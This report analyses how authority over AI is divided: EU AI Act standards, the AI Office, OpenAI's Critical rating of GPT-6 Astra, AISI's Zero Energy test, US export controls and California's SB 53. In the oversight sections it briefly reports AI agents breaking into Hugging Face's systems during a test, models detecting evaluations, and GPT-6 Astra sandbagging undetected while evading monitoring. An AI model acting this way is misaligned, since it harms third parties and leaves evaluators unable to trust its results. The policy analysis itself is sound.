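CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286, the standard on quality management, in July 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* reports that the Official Journal published the reference to it on 14 October. Providers can rely on the standard for the duty in Article 17 once that duty applies. As of December 2026, other important standards, including those on risk management and trustworthiness, were still in development, according to a list on Luxembourg's government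 website Portail Qualité.

Other parts of the Act do apply. Its first bans started in 2025, as did its duties for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and form part of many different systems. The transparency duties followed on 2 August 2026, as the law firm COBALT notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Providers of generative AI systems already on the market had four more months to start marking their output as artificial. The Omnibus also banned AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, from 2 December.

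Kutscher expected national market surveillance authorities to do most of the enforcement, and warned that their resources might differ widely, as they had under EU data protection law. The warning looks sound, because countries were slow to set up these authorities, and this became one of the official reasons for delay. Her claim about industry's advantage is harder to judge. Companies gained time from the postponement, but this does not show they caused it.

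### General-purpose models and the AI Office

Kutscher left out general-purpose models, for which the Act divides authority quite differently. The Commission has exclusive competence over these models and acts through the AI Office, so national authorities do not supervise them. Leaving them out is a serious gap in a study so concerned with the largest AI companies, because those companies develop many of the models on which other systems depend.

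The detailed rules for these models also come from outside the Act, which provides for a code of practice. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission has endorsed one. A provider can rely on an approved code to show that it meets its duties, but the code gives no presumption of conformity. The EU's Omnibus removed the Commission's power to give such a code general legal force through an implementing act. The Commission now assesses whether the code is adequate, taking the AI Board's opinion into account, and publishes the result.

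The code therefore has less legal weight than a harmonised standard, but the Commission has more control over how it is used. With a standard, private bodies write the text and national authorities enforce the duty. With the code, the AI Office helps organise the drafting, the Commission judges the result, and the AI Office then supervises the companies that rely on it. This removes several of the organisations that stood between the Commission and the companies, but the Commission still depends on the companies for most of the information about their models.

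The Omnibus extended the AI Office's reach from models to systems. The Office now has exclusive authority over most systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying model. A start-up that builds a recruitment tool on another company's model answers to a national authority, but if the model's developer builds the same tool, it answers to the AI Office. The Office also supervises AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. It can inspect premises, order access to systems, make a company's promises binding and impose fines. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the Office to act, and the Office must answer within four months.

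These powers are considerable, but the AI Office may not have the staff to use them, since the Omnibus requires "adequate resources" but leaves the amount to the ordinary budget procedure. Kutscher correctly expected the Commission to become stronger, though mainly through guidelines, appointments and the AI Office's support for others. The Omnibus has added direct enforcement.

In *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes*, Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026) map many of the same actors using Coleman's bathtub, a sociological model of how pressure from the top of a society changes what individuals do and how the results feed back to the top. They use the phrase "regulatory space" but not Hancher and Moran's concept. They sort the bodies between the Commission and AI developers into enforcers, standard-setters, those that advise developers and those that advise the Commission. The AI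 Office appears in all four groups. They also see value in some legal uncertainty, because it gives developers and officials room to work out what the rules should mean in practice. But Kutscher's map suggests that the companies with the most expertise are likely to do best in such negotiations.

The Omnibus also affected two of the changes that Kutscher had hoped for. She thought that fundamental rights bodies and market surveillance authorities might form useful links. The new rules strengthen the link by requiring them to cooperate, but also make the rights bodies more dependent on it by routing their requests for documents under the Act through the surveillance authorities. Her plan to bring charities in as notified bodies has progressed less. The legislators instead let many organisations that already assess products under other EU laws assess high-risk AI systems too, if they apply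 for full approval by 28 January 2028. The plan would in any case have had a limited effect on Annex III uses, because notified bodies currently have a role there only for biometric systems. A charity acting as a notified body could not, for example, examine an AI system meant for judges.

This preference for existing organisations fits Thatcher's (2008) finding, in *Reshaping European regulatory space*, that existing organisations limited and shaped EU regulatory reforms. As a result, the EU added new institutions to old ones ("layering") or gave old ones new purposes ("conversion") instead of streamlining the whole system. The AI Office is a new layer above the national authorities, and the product assessors are an example of conversion. Thatcher also found that networks of national regulators were gradually growing stronger, whereas the AI Office has taken over the supervision of some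 companies from them. But national authorities kept authority over AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts, and over systems that police forces, border agencies and financial institutions provide. The preamble to the Omnibus explains these exceptions by citing the specialised supervision that already exists in certain sectors.

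## Who holds authority over the most advanced AI models?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and only a few companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, develop them. The table below sorts these companies and the organisations around them by Scott's four resources, as of December 2026. The sorting is this report's own, because the company documents, test reports and news coverage it draws on do not use Scott's theory. Some entries are open to dispute.

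| | Legal authority | Information | Wealth | Organisational capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Ownership of models; contracts with users and testers | The most, though incomplete | Very large | Researchers, security staff, monitoring systems |
| AI safety institutes | None over releases | Their own test results, where companies grant access | Public budgets | Specialist testers |
| ISO/IEC and NIST | None, unless a law or contract adopts their texts | Expertise of members and advisers | Modest | Committees and drafting procedures |
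| US federal government | Export controls and other existing statutes | Mostly from companies | Very large, including as a customer | Large, but short of AI experts |
| Other governments | Power over their own markets | Mostly from companies and institutes | Varies | Mostly older agencies with new tasks |

Contracts give AI companies considerable authority over their models. A company that decides which security researchers may use a dangerous tool is doing much of what a licensing authority does. When OpenAI prepared to release GPT-6 Astra, it limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company planned to admit more people later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

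AI safety institutes are state-backed technical bodies that test advanced models. Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department. According to the James Madison Institute, a think tank, CAISI's pre-release testing is voluntary, and OpenAI and Anthropic have taken part since 2024. Both institutes can learn things that most outsiders cannot, though OpenAI chose what to share with them. *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company gave testers non-public tools and design details, which made their work more thorough than public materials would have allowed.

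Standards bodies outside the EU have had less influence over frontier models. ISO and IEC, international organisations made up of national bodies, published ISO/IEC 42001 in 2023. It describes how an organisation should manage its AI work, and auditors can certify that a company follows it. In the same year, the US standards agency NIST, which now houses CAISI, published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Both texts mainly cover process, and neither specifies how dangerous a model must be before its developer should hold it back. Companies have decided that themselves.

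### Who decided that GPT-6 Astra was "Critical"?

AI companies publish safety frameworks that name dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each one requires. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, calls such voluntary commitments the governance mechanism that actually operates for the most capable systems. OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Hancher and Moran's argument about timing suggests that companies that wrote frameworks early will keep their advantage, since governments that act later find categories, tests and staff already in place.

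A model receives the framework's highest cybersecurity rating, "Critical", if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human help. It also receives this rating if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. It paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security rules. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra was Critical, partly because the model had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. OpenAI also judged its safeguards good enough for release, and announced the launch two days later in its *Safety overview*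 (2026).

OpenAI therefore set the norm, monitored its own behaviour and corrected it, the three parts of regulation in Scott's sense. The framework requires safeguards even for internal use of such a model, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and the company's corrections delayed parts of Astra's development. It had already halted some training for two weeks after its AI agents, during a cybersecurity test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. This fits Hancher and Moran's observation that regulation tends to follow a crisis, except that here a firm did the regulating.

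AISI supplied outside evidence on 1 December. It had spent five months working with the security firm SpecterOps to build Zero Energy, a simulated company network, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had reviewed the design. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, this one had no deliberately planted weakness. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, counts 12 successes for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

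The models ran without their cyber safeguards, nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The result therefore shows what the models could do under favourable conditions, but is weak evidence of what an ordinary customer could make them do. AISI said it supported OpenAI's view that both models were Critical.

AISI's published findings mattered little to either release. GPT-6 Astra had already been available for three months. AISI finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra on 13 November, according to Constantin, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared four days later, two weeks before AISI published. AISI may have shared its findings with OpenAI earlier, but it had no power to block the launch. OpenAI could have blocked it under its own framework. The US government probably could have too, given what it did to other models in June,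 and the European Commission can order a general-purpose model off the EU market under the AI Act.

AISI still played a substantive part, since it designed the test and its measurements did not rely on OpenAI's benchmarks. But it compared its results with a category that OpenAI wrote and can revise, and the category's wording leaves room for judgement. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private evaluator Irregular, reports that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws but records no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI gave the higher rating anyway, so there is no sign that it used this discretion to rate its own model leniently. However, the decision to put a model on sale depends on whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk rather than on the rating, and OpenAI made that judgement too.

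BT had a similar advantage over Oftel in the 1980s, when it could usually make its own interpretation of its licence prevail. But Oftel could ask another public body to review the licence, whereas AISI has no comparable way to change OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

### Can the US government simply give orders?

Events in the United States in June 2026 look much more like command. President Trump signed an executive order that month setting up a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to frontier models up to 30 days before release. J. Benton Heath pointed out in Just Security that the order did not create mandatory licensing, and that the administration could not lawfully have imposed it without an existing statutory power or a new act of Congress.

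The Commerce Department then used an existing power, imposing export controls on 12 June that made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reports that the public lost access altogether. Access returned on 1 July. According to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under government pressure, it would first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations vetted by federal officials.

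Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. The phrase fits because companies now have reason to seek approval that no statute requires. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says that the administration reportedly finalised the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. The advocacy group Protect Democracy has sued for information about the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Conner notes that outsiders do not know which models the framework covers or who may read it. They therefore cannot tell what part it played in Astra's release.

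This episode is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of regulatory space theory. Hancher and Moran wrote that economic regulation "invariably" involves bargaining. There may have been bargaining before 1 July, but the government's first move was an order that took two leading products off the market. Anthropic's wealth and expertise did not prevent this. The news site Axios described the government's approach as case-by-case intervention without clear rules, which gives companies even less to bargain over than a published licence would.

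Scott's weaker claim, that one body can seldom regulate by command, holds up better. The government had trouble knowing what to do with its power. Banning a model takes little information, but deciding which safeguards would make it safe enough to release requires knowing how it behaves, and the companies have most of that knowledge. PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, a former adviser in the Biden administration, told Politico that the government had neither done the preparatory work nor hired the experts it needed. He called the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system". Khan's past role means he is hardly neutral, but the voluntary framework's main purpose is to get the government access to models, which suggests that the government does need the companies' help.

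The order also depended on Anthropic's ability to cut users off, which it has because it runs its models on servers it controls. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, loses this ability. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) concludes that export controls can then work only at certain chokepoints. When a company keeps its weights private, export controls can work through the company itself.

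The GPT-5.6 case fits Scott's account most closely. OpenAI accepted a restricted launch under pressure, two weeks after the government had shown what it could do to a competitor. British advertisers likewise improved their self-regulation when threatened with legislation. The American arrangement resembles the enforcement pyramids that Scott called "broken in the middle", because the public record shows informal requests at the bottom, a ban at the top and little in between. A government in that position may overreact to a small problem or do nothing about a medium-sized one.

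The US government can therefore give AI companies orders, but it cannot yet regulate them well by doing so. This conclusion is narrower than "negotiated interdependence" because the government and the companies do not need each other equally or for the same things. The government can stop a release without the company's consent, but it still relies on the company's expertise, and the company cannot pass on enough of that expertise to end the reliance.

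### What can other governments do?

Most governments have no frontier developer on their territory. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers twenty such jurisdictions, including the EU, that must deal with technology made elsewhere. It excludes the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading models.

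The researchers read laws, official guidance, codes of practice, national strategies and legislative proposals, and coded each relevant provision separately. They looked for provisions on assessing systemic risks, evaluating models, prohibitions with some means of detecting breaches, and reporting serious incidents. They also recorded where a jurisdiction had no provision, so that readers would not mistake its absence for an omission in the research. The figures are as of 30 July 2026.

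Sixteen jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of the four areas, and eleven of them had provisions in all four. But only five had more than one provision in every area, and only 22 percent of all the provisions were in binding law. Prohibitions covered uses of AI systems nearly four times as often as the systems' capabilities, so enforcement usually can't begin until someone misuses a system. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the study legally required developers to have their models evaluated. Almost no evaluation body had the power to act on its findings.

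The researchers included strategies and proposals, which bind no one, when they calculated the 22 percent, so a government that publishes many plans will have a low share of binding provisions even if its laws are strict. Counting provisions also gives a minor reporting rule the same weight as a major ban. The finding about evaluation duties is better evidence of weakness because it does not depend on how many other documents a government has produced.

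Four in five of the governance bodies in the study had mandates older than general-purpose AI. They tend to regulate the same organisations as before, such as banks or online platforms that use a model, and seldom the company that built it. This fits Hancher and Moran's argument that routines determine which issues and organisations enter a regulatory space. Routine gives governments authority over a model's users, while a developer in another country decides how the model is trained and what safeguards it has.

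Whether a large market can compensate for this is disputed. Schwab and colleagues report Christoph's argument that a company can sell the same model everywhere and supply more paperwork in Europe, so strict European rules need not spread. They contrast this with Iradukunda's argument that the EU's code of practice requires changes to the model itself, which would be expensive to make for one market alone. If Iradukunda is right, the EU has more influence over frontier developers than its distance from them suggests. Schwab and colleagues also cite research from the think tank Chatham House, which argues that global coordination will stay blocked while private firms hold the data on what models can do. This is an obstacle in addition to the lack of an international tie-breaker.

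### California's use of company frameworks

California has taken a different approach with Senate Bill 53, enacted in 2025, which holds companies to safety standards, many of which they choose themselves. The law defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 computing operations. The largest developers must write, publish, and follow a safety framework, and report "critical safety incidents" to the state. The attorney general can seek penalties if they break these rules.

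California's law resembles enforced self-regulation, except that the state does not approve companies' frameworks, so a company that makes vague commitments has less to comply with. The law makes it harder for companies to abandon a promise quietly, but it may also discourage them from making ambitious ones.

The reporting duty also has gaps. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison by Gomez and others, which found that neither California's law nor the EU's AI Act has a way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report. Neither requires companies to report near misses. A regulator could therefore miss a pattern that the company can see in its own records.

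According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a December 2025 executive order sought to discourage state AI regulation and told White House advisers to work with Congress on a federal law to override such regulation. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so California keeps its authority unless Congress or the courts remove it. Formal power over frontier companies is therefore divided within the United States as well as between countries.

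### Do many overseers prevent capture?

Several organisations now examine the same frontier models. The GPT-6 Astra system card lists AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, as outside testers of the model's alignment (whether it pursues the goals its developers intend). Irregular tested its cyber capabilities, and OpenAI had promised to involve government agencies. Scott's account of British prisons implies that having several overseers should make regulatory capture difficult.

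The organisations produce some independent evidence. AISI built its own network, and Irregular reached a more cautious conclusion about hardened targets than OpenAI did. AISI also did not play down the danger, despite its dependence on OpenAI. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said publicly that the institute had expected Zero Energy to hold out for much longer.

But AISI's finding agreed with OpenAI's own rating, so it is a weak test of independence. A stronger test would be whether an institute could publicly give a model a worse rating than its developer had and still get access to the next model. Even when testers use different methods, they all depend on the developer for access. OpenAI said in August that it would work with "select" safety organisations and recommend security controls to outside testers for their riskier work. Unlike prison inspectors, who do not need the prison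 company to select them, these organisations need OpenAI to select them, though there may be good reasons for this and for the security recommendations, given what had happened at Hugging Face.

Governments could also restrict access. Conner asks whether the unpublished American framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. AISI's November test shows that the framework did not block the institute's access to GPT-6.2 Astra, but a later version might block access to another model. AISI would then lose its information because of a decision in Washington rather than regulatory capture by OpenAI.

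Overseers who rely on the same source of information can all make the same mistake, even if they are all honest. Rost observes that recent models can detect an evaluation and change their behaviour, and that full access to a model's weights and training records does not solve this. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected in tests that pushed it to evade monitoring. The company did not find that the model does this in ordinary use. But if a model did hide an ability, AISI, Apollo Research and OpenAI could all miss it for the same reason, and adding another tester with similar methods would help little. The firm still knows its own operations better than the regulator does, as Scott's theory assumes, but its knowledge is also incomplete.

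The overseers' interests may also overlap with the company's, because an administration that relies on a company's products has something to lose by withdrawing them. In September 2026 OpenAI agreed to waive licence fees for American federal, state, local and tribal governments and to halve their usage charges, according to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense*. This discount is a weaker tie than the Treasury's shareholding in BT, however, and the government had been willing to restrict GPT-5.6 before the deal.

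The number of overseers is a poor measure of protection when a company can decide which of them to admit, though none of this proves capture. A legal right of access would limit the company's control more than another voluntary tester would. The EU's AI Office can demand access to models under the AI Act, but AISI and CAISI still rely largely on companies' agreement.
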